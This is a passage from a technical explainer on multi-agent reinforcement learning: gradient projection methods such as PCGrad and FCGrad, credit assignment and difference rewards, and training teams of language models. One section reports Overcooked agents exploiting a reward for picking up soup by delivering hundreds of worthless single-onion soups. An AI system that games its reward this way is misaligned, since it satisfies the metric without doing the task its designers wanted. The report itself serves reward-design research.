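The schemes described so far, whether their weights are fixed or change with the situation, add the rewards together before the agent learns from them, so the agent sees only the total. A total of 2 might mean that the agent did well or that the others did, and the agent has to work out from many such totals which actions help whom.

The designer can instead record the two rewards separately and combine what the agent learns from them. Most current agents use a neural network as their policy and learn by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The gradient of an objective, such as the agent's own return, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that objective fastest. To estimate a gradient, the agent usually also learns a value estimate, which predicts the return from each state, and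 checks whether an action led to a higher or lower return than predicted. The two objectives can have separate value estimates, gradients or even policies.

Keeping the individual and group objectives separate changes little by itself. The gradient of a weighted sum of two returns is the same weighted sum of their gradients, so an agent that adds the two gradients with fixed weights has the same incentives as one trained on a mixed reward. The incentives differ only if the rule for combining the gradients depends on something else, such as whether they point in similar directions.

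### When gradients conflict

Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, which means they point more than 90° apart. Suppose a policy has two parameters. The gradient of the agent's own return is g_ind = (1, 0), and the gradient of the group's return is g_col = (−1, 2). Their inner product is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −1, so a small step along either gradient lowers the other objective.

Projection removes the part of one gradient that opposes the other. For the agent's own gradient, the formula is

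g_ind − (g_ind · g_col / |g_col|²) × g_col = (1, 0) + 0.2 × (−1, 2) = (0.8, 0.4)

Projecting the group gradient in the same way gives (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2). For a small step, each objective changes by about the step size times the inner product of the update and that objective's gradient. The table leaves out the step size.

| Update | Direction | Change in own return | Change in group return |
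|---|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | (1, 0) | +1 | −1 |
| Group gradient | (−1, 2) | −1 | +5 |
| Plain average | (0, 1) | 0 | +2 |
| Own gradient, projected | (0.8, 0.4) | +0.8 | 0 |
| Group gradient, projected | (0, 2) | 0 | +4 |
| Average of both projections | (0.4, 1.2) | +0.4 | +2 |

The plain average leaves the agent's own return unchanged here only because of the numbers chosen. If the group gradient were twice as long, at (−2, 4), the average would be (−0.5, 2) and the agent's own return would fall. The projected own gradient would still be (0.8, 0.4), because the projection uses the group gradient's direction but not its length.

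The last row shows PCGrad, which *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced for training one network on several tasks. It projects each conflicting gradient, leaves gradients that agree unchanged, and combines the results. Yu and colleagues point out that conflict alone is harmless, since the average gradient is still the right direction to improve the average objective. Conflict becomes a problem when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the objectives curve sharply. A large step then improves the objective with the longer gradient less than expected and harms the other more than expected.

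PCGrad can stall when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because both projections are then zero. This always happens in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, although Yu and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice. In that game, an agent's policy is a single probability of cooperating. Raising it always lowers the agent's own expected reward and raises the group's, so the agents keep their initial probabilities. Both would gain if they cooperated together, but each agent's gradient accounts only for changes to its own policy. With reward exchange, the same agents would cooperate at any self-interest weight below 0.6. Longer games offer more scope for projection, because an agent can change its behaviour in one state without changing it in another.

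### How FCGrad chooses an update

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, adapted projection to agents with their own goals. Their method, FCGrad, aims for fairness as well as a high group return. It defines the group return as the average over all agents. Agents see one another's rewards but train separately, and each repeats these steps:

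1. It learns two value estimates, one for its own return (V_ind) and one for the group return (V_col).
2. It uses them to calculate the two gradients, g_ind and g_col.
3. If the inner product is zero or positive, it updates its policy with (1 − β) × g_ind + β × g_col, where β is a fixed weight.
4. If the inner product is negative, it compares V_ind with V_col. It projects the gradient of the lower objective and uses that gradient alone.

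In the example, an agent earning less than the group average would use (0.8, 0.4), which raises its own return without lowering the group's and so helps it catch up. An agent earning more than the average would use (0, 2), which raises the group's return without lowering its own.

Like reward exchange, this method works poorly when agents' rewards are in different units. An agent whose reward is in smaller units than everyone else's will appear far ahead in step 4, so it will put the group first in every conflict.

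### Tests in three unequal games

Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad in three games that give some agents an advantage. In Unfair Coins, a green agent and a red agent each get a reward of 1 for any coin they collect, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. Fifteen of every 16 coins are green. In the four-agent versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, two agents start near the apples and two start farther away.

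The table gives the Gini coefficient of the agents' own returns. It is 0 when all agents earn the same. If no return is negative, its maximum is 0.5 with two agents and 0.75 with four. All results are averages over four random seeds.

| Method | Unfair Coins | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group reward only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own reward only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
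| Fixed weights, no projection | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| Altruistic Gradient Adjustment | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

Agents trained with FCGrad had the most equal returns in Unfair Coins and Clean Up. In Clean Up, when agents were trained only on the group reward, one collected most of the apples while another mainly cleaned. FCGrad achieved a similar average return, and its worst-off agent earned more than the worst-off agent under any other method.

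In Commons Harvest, inequity aversion, which penalizes agents for earning more or less than others, produced slightly more equal returns than FCGrad. This was partly because its agents learned little and all earned low returns. FCGrad had a higher average, geometric mean and minimum return.

The agents in the row without projection used the same β as FCGrad but added the gradients whether or not they conflicted, so comparing the two shows how much of the improvement comes from handling conflicts. Relative to training on the group reward alone, fixed weights achieved 92% of FCGrad's reduction in the Gini coefficient in Unfair Coins and 87% in Clean Up, but only 40% in Commons Harvest. Most of the gain in fairness in the first two games therefore came from including the agent's own reward. The remaining differences are hard to judge because the Gini figures don't include a measure of spread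 between seeds.

PCGrad's poor result in Clean Up may also come mostly from its weighting rather than from projection. PCGrad weighted the two gradients equally when they agreed, whereas FCGrad and the fixed-weight agents gave the group gradient a weight of 0.7.

### Gaps in the guarantees

Kim and Sycara state two theorems about FCGrad. The first is that, for a small enough step size, neither the agent's own return nor the group's ever falls. The second is that the gap between these two returns shrinks to zero, so all agents end up with the same return.

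The first theorem relies on a lemma that a small enough step increases an objective if the update has a positive inner product with that objective's gradient. A projected update has zero inner product with the gradient of the objective it is meant to protect, so the lemma doesn't apply. The proof's claim that this objective does not decrease is therefore unsupported, and it is true only to first order, when curvature is ignored.

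For example, let the two policy parameters be x and y, and let the group return be −x + 2y − (x² + y²)/2. Its gradient at (0, 0) is (−1, 2), as before. A step of 0.1 along (0.8, 0.4) leads to (0.08, 0.04), where the first two terms cancel and the squared terms lower the group return by 0.004. Halving the step reduces the loss to 0.001, but a step of any size in this direction causes some loss. The loss of 0.004 is small compared with the gain of 0.08 in the agent's own return from the same step, but such losses can add up over many updates.

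The theorem also treats each return as a function of one agent's parameters, although all agents learn at once. If a change in one agent's policy raises its own return by 3 and lowers its partner's by 1, its own return and the average both rise. There is then no conflict, so FCGrad makes the change even though the partner is worse off.

The second theorem assumes that conflicts keep recurring for as long as the returns differ. Kim and Sycara consider this reasonable near an equilibrium but acknowledge that it may fail in practice, partly because β influences how often conflicts occur. The proof also requires that the step sizes shrink over time and that those used during conflicts add up to infinity, which recurrence alone does not guarantee. For example, if the step size is 1/t and conflicts occur only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the step sizes used during conflicts add up to just 2,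 which may be too little to close the gap between the returns.

The proof also assumes that a projected gradient is at least half as long as the shorter of the two original gradients, which is false when the original gradients are nearly opposite. In the prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose one agent starts by cooperating 80% of the time and the other 20%. They earn 0.84 and 3.84 on average. Their gradients conflict at every step and every projected update is zero, so the returns never become equal.

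Equal returns can also require a lower total for the group. In Unfair Coins, the best total is 1 per coin, with each agent taking only its own colour. Green then earns 15/16 and red 1/16. To earn as much as green, red would have to take about 23% of the green coins, and the total would fall to 0.56. If the agents start from the best total, they can't equalise their returns without lowering it, so the two theorems can't both hold.

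### Altruistic Gradient Adjustment

FCGrad followed an earlier method that combines the gradients without projecting either of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, call it Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, or AgA. They work with losses, which are negative returns, so agents move against the gradient. The adjusted gradient is

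g_col + λ × (g_ind + H × g_col)

H is the Hessian of the group loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss's gradient changes from point to point. λ sets the strength of the adjustment. At each update, the method chooses the sign of λ to draw the agents towards stable points of the group loss, to which they return after a small disturbance, and away from unstable ones.

This rule can reverse the influence of the agent's own interest. Suppose the group loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0, and λ has a magnitude of 0.5. At x = 1, both g_col and H × g_col are 1. If the agent's own gradient is also 1, the rule makes λ positive, and the adjusted gradient is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 2. If the agent's own gradient is −3, the agent would prefer a higher x, but the rule makes λ negative, and the adjusted gradient is 1 − 0.5 × (−3 + 1) = 2. The agent therefore moves towards the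 group's optimum equally fast in both cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their main focus is convergence to stable points of the group objective.

In a two-player public goods game with a best possible total of 3, AgA reached 2.90, compared with 2.81 when agents followed only the group gradient and 2.32 when they followed only their own. In a five-agent version of Clean Up, its total was about 56% above the next best method, averaged over three seeds. Li and colleagues also adapted a StarCraft II battle to reward each of ten units for the damage that unit dealt and penalize it if it died. AgA won 93% of these battles, more than any other method tested.

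Kim and Sycara found much weaker results for AgA. In their version of Clean Up, agents trained with AgA struggled to learn, and in Commons Harvest they did worse than those trained with FCGrad. Kim and Sycara used different numbers of agents and starting positions than Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues also added an equality term to AgA's group objective in these games, so the gradient adjustment may not be the only reason AgA outperformed agents trained on the plain group reward.

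### Two policies for each agent

The most complete way to separate the two objectives is to give each its own policy. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called IRAT, for teams whose only real goal is the shared one. The team reward is too rare to learn from easily, so the designer adds frequent individual rewards, such as one for a good pass in football, only as a learning aid.

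Each agent has an individual policy and a team policy. The individual policy acts in the environment and learns from the individual rewards. The team policy learns from the team rewards in the same experience, with a correction because the individual policy chose the actions. Two penalties keep the policies similar. One pulls the team policy towards the individual policy and is stronger early in training, so that the team policy picks up basic skills. The other pulls the individual policy towards the team policy and is stronger later, so that the individual policy explores behaviour useful to the team. After training, the agents use only their team policies.

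Wang and colleagues tested IRAT with individual rewards of varying quality:

- In Predator-Prey, the rewards were useful. Predators earned individual rewards for approaching and hitting prey, but the team scored only when at least two hit the same one.
- In Spread, they were misleading. Agents lost reward for being far from the nearest undiscovered landmark. Discovering one made the next landmark count, and the sudden penalty discouraged them from finishing the first.
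- In Attack, they conflicted with the goal. Three agents had to reach a landmark smaller than themselves, which made collisions unavoidable, but each collision cost them individual reward.

IRAT earned the highest team reward in all three. In Predator-Prey, PCGrad and a method with two value estimates both did worse than training on the individual rewards alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to each method using a single policy for both objectives, since a team reward too rare to learn from can disrupt what the policy learns from the individual rewards.

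In a five-a-side football simulation, IRAT scored an average of six goals per game within 5 million training steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Agents trained only on the team reward scored as many goals near the end of the 50 million steps, so IRAT's advantage here was speed. IRAT would not suit a social dilemma in which the agents' own rewards matter in themselves, because the final policy isn't trained to protect them.

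### Newer ways to combine separate estimates

Some methods from 2026 keep a separate estimate for each agent's return but combine them into one fair objective. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that FCGrad lacks an analysis of equilibria. In their method, every agent considers how an action affects each agent's return and divides each effect by

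(ν + that agent's expected return)^α

The small constant ν keeps the divisor positive. At α = 0, all agents have equal weight and the objective is the total return. At α = 1, an agent with an expected return of 10 has about a tenth the weight of one with an expected return of 1, and the objective favours outcomes with a high product of returns. As α grows, the objective depends increasingly on the worst-off agent.

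Xu and colleagues prove that the exact version of the method never lowers this objective and that the policies it approaches are Nash equilibria. Unlike FCGrad's agents, these agents update one at a time, each accounting for the earlier updates. But the equilibria are for a game in which every agent maximizes the fair objective, so an agent interested only in its own reward might still gain by deviating. The proof also requires positive rewards and agents that can see the whole state.

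In Commons Harvest, the practical versions collected slightly more apples than the same algorithms trained on the total reward, and divided them more equally. In Clean Up, they collected about as many apples as those algorithms, and a simpler method without guarantees seemed to do better. That method comes from the team's earlier paper, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), where it was fairer and more efficient in Clean Up than maximising the total reward. Training became unstable when α was above 1, because the objective then depended heavily on the agents that were learning worst. The comparison does not include FCGrad.

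In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model to be both helpful and harmless, so the setting has two objectives but only one agent. Their method projects conflicting gradients. When the gradients agree, it reduces the influence of the longer one. For example, it moves a 9:1 ratio of lengths part of the way towards 3:1.

| Version | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
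|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.59 | 6.90 |
| Without projection | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Without the rule for agreeing gradients | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| Without either | 5.19 | 6.70 |

Most of the gain came from the rule for gradients that agree. Gradients rarely conflicted, and never did in the two versions without this rule. Social dilemmas probably produce more conflict, but projection also contributed much less than the weights in FCGrad's results on Unfair Coins and Clean Up.

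### The cost of separation

Keeping the objectives separate requires more computation. FCGrad needs a second value estimate and a second gradient, and IRAT needs a second policy. In the public goods game, each AgA update took 2.7 times as long as an ordinary update, but AgA needed so few updates that its total training time was slightly shorter.

Separation can also make learning more sensitive to noise. Agents estimate gradients from limited experience, and the group gradient is often especially noisy because every agent's actions affect it. An error in either gradient can change the sign of their inner product, which changes FCGrad's update abruptly. Suppose the gradients are close to (1, 0) and (0, 2), almost at right angles, and β is 0.5. If the inner product is just above zero, the update is about (0.5, 1). If it is just below zero, the update is about (1, 0) or (0, 2), so the agent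 ignores one objective almost completely. PCGrad's update doesn't jump this way, because projection barely changes gradients that are almost at right angles.

The designer still has to tune a weight for each game, as with a mixed reward. FCGrad uses projection only when the gradients conflict, and otherwise uses the weight β. Kim and Sycara set β to 0.5 in Unfair Coins, 0.7 in Clean Up and 0.8 in Commons Harvest, which correspond to self-interest weights of 0.75, 0.475 and 0.4. In Commons Harvest, FCGrad worked best with β between 0.7 and 0.8.

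## Dividing the group reward among agents

Each agent has to learn which of its own actions raise the group reward, whatever weight the designer gives that reward. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and it gets harder as the group grows.

### How a shared reward hides an agent's effect

Suppose each of n agents tosses a coin to decide whether to do a job worth 1 to the group. One agent's choice changes the group reward by 1, while the other agents' choices make it vary with a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/2. An agent needs about 4(n − 1) episodes to estimate its own effect with a standard error half the size of that effect, which is 40 episodes in a group of 11 and 400 in a group of 101.

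The coin tosses stand for exploration, in which learning agents try actions partly at random. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that agents have trouble telling their teammates' exploration from randomness in the environment, and that this is harder when they see only part of what their teammates do.

Some agents end up contributing nothing, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called the lazy agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. A lazy agent collects the reward for its teammate's success, as when a robot walks away while its partner picks up a resource. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) suggest that such agents fail to learn whether they caused the reward. Their method estimated whether each agent's observations had a causal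 link to the team reward and penalised agents without one, which improved the team's results.

A beginner can also help the group most by doing nothing. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that once one agent has learned a useful policy, another may stop exploring because its attempts disturb the first. Suppose a skilled robot delivers 10 boxes per episode. A beginner delivers 1 but gets in the way, so the skilled robot delivers 3 fewer and the total falls to 8. A beginner trained on the group reward then learns to stand still, even if it could deliver 8 boxes after some practice. An individual reward would give it credit for its one box, which may partly explain why Willis and colleagues' agents did best when they kept some self-interest.

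### Two requirements for an agent's reward

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, set out two properties that an agent's reward should have. One is that it should rank the agent's actions as the group reward does, so that, with the other agents' actions fixed, any change of action that raises the agent's reward also raises the group's. They call such a reward factored.

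The reward should also respond mainly to the agent's own action, because that makes learning easier. Wolpert and Tumer measure this with opacity (lower is better), which is roughly how much the reward changes when other agents act differently, divided by how much it changes when the agent itself does.

Suppose an agent can clean a river, pick an apple or stay idle. Cleaning lets its teammates pick 3 more apples, and picking gives the agent 1 apple. Without its help, the teammates pick 2 apples on a bad day and 10 on a good one. The agent's own reward has low opacity, but it ranks the actions wrongly because it is 1 for picking and 0 for cleaning. The group reward correctly ranks cleaning above picking. However, its opacity is high because it changes by 8 between a bad and a good day and by only 2 between picking and cleaning, a ratio of 4. An agent that cleans on a bad day and picks on a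 good one sees group rewards of 5 and 11, and may conclude that picking is better.

Wolpert and Tumer compare the group reward to stock options. Options give every employee a reason to raise the share price, but they work better in a small company, where employees can see how their own work affects the price.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Both requirements can be met by subtracting the part of the group reward that the agent's action doesn't affect. Let G(a, o) be the group reward when the agent takes action a and the others take actions o. The difference reward compares this with the group reward if the agent had taken a fixed default action c:

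difference reward = G(a, o) − G(c, o)

If the default is to do nothing, this is the agent's own reward plus its effect on the other agents' rewards. Cleaning then earns 0 + 3 = 3 and picking earns 1 + 0 = 1.

The aristocrat utility replaces the fixed default with the agent's average behaviour:

aristocrat utility = G(a, o) − average of G(a′, o) over the actions a′ in the agent's policy

If the agent cleans half the time and picks half the time, the average is 2 more than the teammates' harvest. Cleaning therefore earns 3 − 2 = 1 and picking earns 1 − 2 = −1.

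| Action | Own reward | Group reward, bad day | Group reward, good day | Difference reward | Aristocrat utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 5 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Pick | 1 | 3 | 11 | 1 | −1 |

Both new rewards are the same on good and bad days, and both favour cleaning. The ranking is safe because neither baseline, meaning the amount subtracted, depends on the action that the agent actually took. If the baseline is b(o), the gain from choosing action a₁ instead of a₂ is

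[G(a₁, o) − b(o)] − [G(a₂, o) − b(o)] = G(a₁, o) − G(a₂, o)

The baseline cancels, so the agent gains the same amount as the group. A designer can therefore replace the group reward in a mixed reward with a difference reward. If the group term has weight w_G, the agent in the example prefers cleaning when w_G is above 0.5 with either reward.

Agents with difference rewards also have the same equilibria as agents that share all rewards, including bad equilibria such as all three drivers taking detours. Difference rewards also don't help the beginner robot, whose attempt to deliver boxes earns 8 − 10 = −2.

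This cancellation applies to one decision at a time. In a longer game, an agent's earlier actions affect later states and their baselines, so an agent that maximises the sum of its difference rewards might seek out states with a low baseline. Many learning methods avoid this by using the baseline only to evaluate the action taken in the current state.

In that example, the other agents had no influence on the agent's difference reward because its effect on the group reward didn't depend on what they did. In the earlier road example, the effect does depend on the other vehicle, so a vehicle on the North road has a difference reward of 9 − 4 = 5 if the other is on the South road and 4 − 5 = −1 if both are on the North road. Wolpert and Tumer note that in general no set of factored rewards has zero opacity for every agent.

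Under mild approximations, the aristocrat utility has the lowest expected opacity of all rewards of this form, but it is awkward to use because it depends on the agent's current policy, which changes as soon as the agent starts learning from the reward. Wolpert and Tumer's alternative is a difference reward whose default is an average action, such as one third of each of three possible moves. No agent could take this action, but a program can often still calculate the group reward for it. Wolpert and Tumer report that this default almost always works better than a default of doing nothing.

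Their test problem was a bar that is dull when too few people come and unpleasant when too many do. Each agent chooses a night, and the group reward is everyone's total enjoyment. In their earlier experiments on this problem, difference rewards produced results orders of magnitude better than the shared reward did.

### Learning each agent's share

Computing an agent's difference reward requires knowing what the group reward would have been if that agent had been absent or had taken a default action. A designer with a simulator can calculate this, but without one the program has to estimate it from experience.

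Sunehag and colleagues trained a network that splits the team's estimated value into a sum of one value per agent. Each agent then chooses the action that maximizes its own value. QMIX, the joint method in the electric-car study, replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when one agent's value rises. So if every agent picks its own best action, the team still gets the combination of actions with the highest estimated team value.

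Another method, COMA, trains a central network to estimate the value of each action an agent could have taken while the others' actions stay the same. This network has to cover every combination of the agents' actions, and ten agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations.

### Teams that act in sequence

In many teams of language models, agents act in turn and see what earlier agents did. An agent's action then affects the group reward both directly and through later agents' responses. The ordinary aristocrat utility omits the indirect effect because it holds the other agents' actions fixed.

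*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian et al., 2026) extends the aristocrat utility to such teams. An agent's credit is the expected team reward given its action and all earlier actions, minus the expected team reward given only the earlier actions. Both expectations average over the later agents' responses. The baseline again doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so it doesn't change how the agent's actions rank.

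For example, suppose a planner chooses plan A, worth 1, or plan B, worth 0, each half the time. A programmer then either tests the code, which is worth 4, or doesn't, which is worth 0. The programmer tests 75% of the time after plan A and 25% after plan B. The planner's credit for choosing plan A has two parts:

- direct effect: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- indirect effect: 3 − 2 = 1, because the programmer's expected contribution is 3 after plan A and 2 on average

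The planner's total credit is 1.5. The programmer's credit is 4 − 3 = 1 if it then tests the code and 0 − 3 = −3 if it doesn't. The planner's contribution cancels out of the programmer's credit because the plan was already fixed.

COSAC estimates these amounts from ordinary attempts at the task. It first fits a model in which the team reward is the sum of one number for each agent's action. It then samples how later agents would respond to different actions and scores the results with the model. This takes extra computation but no further measurements of the real reward.

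### Shared and individual credit by team size

Deshmukh and colleagues tested COSAC on a one-round game in which agents choose in turn among four actions. The team reward combines a value for each action with values for pairs of actions. They compared three other methods:

- MA-GRPO gives every agent the same team reward.
- HA-GRPO does too, but reweights the data to correct for updates already made to earlier agents.
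- C3 tries alternative actions in the real environment. It can afford fewer updates, because every trial counts towards the same budget of reward measurements.

The table shows normalised regret, which measures how far the team falls short of the best reward during training, so lower is better. Each figure is an average over 300 runs of each of 15 versions of the game.

| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents | 8 agents | 10 agents |
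|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GRPO (shared credit) | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| HA-GRPO | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.253 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.102 |

Plain shared credit did best with two agents, probably because a single teammate adds little noise, while COSAC's fitted model adds errors of its own. The two methods performed almost equally with four agents, and COSAC's regret was 18% lower with ten. Shared credit got worse only slowly as teams grew. In a separate test with 16 agents, shared credit's estimates had about 30 times the mean squared error of COSAC's, but the results for smaller teams suggest that a large gain in accuracy brings a much smaller gain in learning.

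HA-GRPO scaled worst because its correction factors multiply from one agent to the next, which compounds their noise. COSAC doesn't need these factors because it updates agents in the order they act. When it updates one agent, the later agents still have the policies that produced the data.

Counting the indirect effect helped COSAC only when later agents depended strongly on earlier ones. When this dependence was weak, a version that ignored this effect did as well or slightly better. The full version did clearly better when agents almost always copied the agent before them.

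Individual credit can be worse than shared credit if the fitted model is wrong. Deshmukh and colleagues built a two-agent game that gives a reward of 1 if both agents choose odd numbers or both choose even numbers, and −1 otherwise. No sum of separate values can describe this reward, because whether one agent's choice is good depends on the other's. COSAC's regret was 0.144, compared with 0.104 for shared credit. Adding a term for every pair of actions lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084. But in a game where the actions did have separate values, the same terms raised its regret from 0.160 to 0.183, because the model had more numbers to estimate from the same data. With ten agents and four actions each, the model would need 720 pair terms in addition to 40 single ones.

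The evidence from language models is less clear. Deshmukh and colleagues trained four models to plan, write, review and finalise short programs, and rewarded them only for the tests that the final program passed. COSAC had 61% lower regret than shared credit, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward. Without that task, regret was 24% lower. Of the ten tasks, COSAC did better on four, equally well on two and worse on four.

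### Paying only the agent that acts

One way to divide a group reward is to credit the agent that visibly completes each step. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, tested this in Overcooked, a cooking game. In one kitchen, a counter separates two chefs. One passes ingredients across it, and the other cooks them. The team receives a reward of 20 for each three-onion soup it delivers. Smaller rewards for earlier steps include 3 for putting an ingredient into the pot.

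The average return was 0.4 when only the acting chef received these smaller rewards and 65.6 when the chefs split them equally. The team's total reward for each event was the same in both cases.

The researchers repeated the test with a better reward scheme, in which each ingredient placed in the pot earned 4.5 for the cook and 1.5 for the supplier. Giving all 6 to the cook instead lowered the return by 67.7, again to 0.4, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The supplier stopped supplying ingredients because it got no reward for doing so. The return fell in every run, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 52.5 to 83.6.

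In Wolpert and Tumer's terms, rewarding only the acting chef gives a clear signal with the wrong ranking. Difference rewards would credit both chefs. If a soup worth 20 needs both of them, removing either one loses all 20, so each gets a difference reward of 20. These rewards can add up to 40 because training rewards are only signals for learning and don't have to add up to a fixed total.

Urgun and Gungor showed a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which actions the current rewards favoured, then let it revise the reward program. The original scheme gave agents a reward of 5 for picking up any cooked soup, and they exploited this. In 150 test episodes they delivered 407 soups, all worthless, and 386 of them contained a single onion. In a trial that added only a penalty for worthless soups, the return was zero. It rose to 110.7 when the model also shared the credit for placing ingredients and added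 a small penalty for picking up a dish too early.

In the final comparison, the scheme averaged 87.2, compared with 37.3 for one the same model designed without information about incentives. Its lead over the equal split's 65.6 could be due to chance, since there were only five runs of each. The effect of who gets the credit is much better established, but it applies only if each agent learns from its own training reward, because the two arrangements are equivalent under a method that adds the rewards together before learning.

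### Help that nobody sees

The supplier's help was visible, since an onion appeared on the counter. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) studies help that the recipient can't detect. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets a small reward for opening its door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Agents see only the nine cells around them, so one that finds the key can't tell whether the other left it there.

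None of the nine learning methods did as well as random behaviour at opening both doors. COMA, QMIX and the value-splitting method of Sunehag and colleagues almost stopped dropping the key, although they were designed for credit assignment. Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help.

When agents also received their own last action as an input, a plain policy-gradient method learned to open both doors much more often than chance, while the specialised methods that the researchers retested still failed. The plain policy-gradient agents had a memory, so receiving their last action let them connect the later reward with having dropped the key. Their results varied widely between runs. Success became more consistent when the update included a term that estimates how the agent's own learning affects the collective reward. To calculate this term, the agent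 must know which part of its reward is collective. Removing either the individual or the collective reward reduced success.

Even with perfect credit assignment, each agent gets little credit for helping until the other has learned to use the help. If the partner finds the key and its door only 2% of the time, dropping the key adds just 0.02 to the expected value of a collective reward of 1, compared with 0.8 if the partner succeeds 80% of the time.

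### When a cooperation bonus is redundant

In *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, six charging stations decide whether to accept each car. A successful charge earns a reward of 1. To spread cars evenly, a station also gets a bonus of up to 0.2 for accepting a car when the station is less busy than average. Removing this small bonus raised QMIX's average reward from 0.759 to 0.809, probably because QMIX already learns from the joint reward.

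Stations that learned independently didn't benefit from the bonus either, scoring 0.561 with it and 0.584 without it. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 episodes, so differences this small may be due to chance.

The advantage of QMIX itself is better supported. Over five longer runs, stations trained with QMIX accepted 94.0% of cars, compared with 72.4% for independent stations. But better credit assignment may not explain the whole difference, because QMIX also used neural networks, while the independent stations stored their estimates in tables.

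### One signal for every agent

The strongest evidence against the need for individual credit comes from a team of language models. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation in which a chief executive can hire up to eight specialists. After each attempt, the training program compares the organisation's total reward with that of other attempts at the same task. It then applies the result to everything each agent wrote, without estimating individual contributions.

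Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, an organisation with eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 percentage points on average. Another model built from the same base but without this training did worse as an organisation than as a single agent on 12 of the 16. The agents also learned new ways to work together. For example, the share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

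Much of the organisation's advantage over a single agent came from doing more computation. A single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain, but took about three times as long. Zarov and colleagues didn't train the same organisation with individual credit, which might have helped its agents learn faster. Kimi K2.5's developers trained only the agent that assigns work and kept its subagents fixed, partly because they couldn't tell which agents deserved credit.

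Avalon-M1's result is compatible with Deshmukh and colleagues' finding that shared credit gets worse only slowly up to ten agents. Several features of its training may also have made individual credit less important, though Zarov and colleagues didn't test them separately:

- All agents use the same model, so one can't stay unskilled while another learns. A fifth of the attempts also used a single agent, whose reward depended on its own work alone. Whatever the model learned there was available to every specialist.
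- The model could already do useful work, because it had first learned from 38,374 examples. Unlike the agents with the key, its specialists didn't have to wait for their partners to become competent before their help paid off.
- The program compared 16 attempts at each task, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks, much like removing good and bad days from the apple example. Each update used at least 200 such groups, or 3,200 attempts. In the coin-toss example, nine agents would need only about 32 episodes, although a real attempt involves far more decisions.
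- Agents shared a message board and could read one another's full records, so help was rarely hidden.
- The rules discouraged idleness. Attempts had a time limit, which made parallel work valuable, and the organisation lost reward if it hired fewer specialists than it was allowed. The program also excluded some faulty output, such as endlessly repeated text, so an agent that got stuck in this way didn't get credit for its team's success.

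## Agreement bonuses in negotiation

The specialists in an Avalon-M1 organisation all work towards one result, but negotiators usually act for different people, and a deal takes effect only if every negotiator accepts it. The designer therefore has to decide how much to reward agents for reaching an agreement, whatever its terms.

A negotiator's reward can include all four parts of a mixed reward: the deal's value to the agent, its joint value to all parties, a bonus for reaching any deal, and a process term for conduct during the negotiation. The designer can also reward speed, usually through a small penalty for each round.

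Even without a penalty for slow talks, discounting reduces the value of a late agreement and affects how the agents split it. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model, two agents take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each round of delay multiplies its value by γ. The proposer only has to leave its partner as much as the partner would get by refusing and proposing next. If the proposer's share is x, then 1 − x = γx, so x = 1/(1 + γ). The first proposer gets 67% of the pie at γ = 0.5, 53% at 0.9 and just over 50% at 0.99. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, the discount factor determines the outcome, and more training does not remove the first proposer's advantage.

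### Walk-away values and harmful deals

An agent's walk-away value is what it gets if the talks fail, such as the price another buyer has already offered. A deal worth less than this leaves the agent worse off than no deal.

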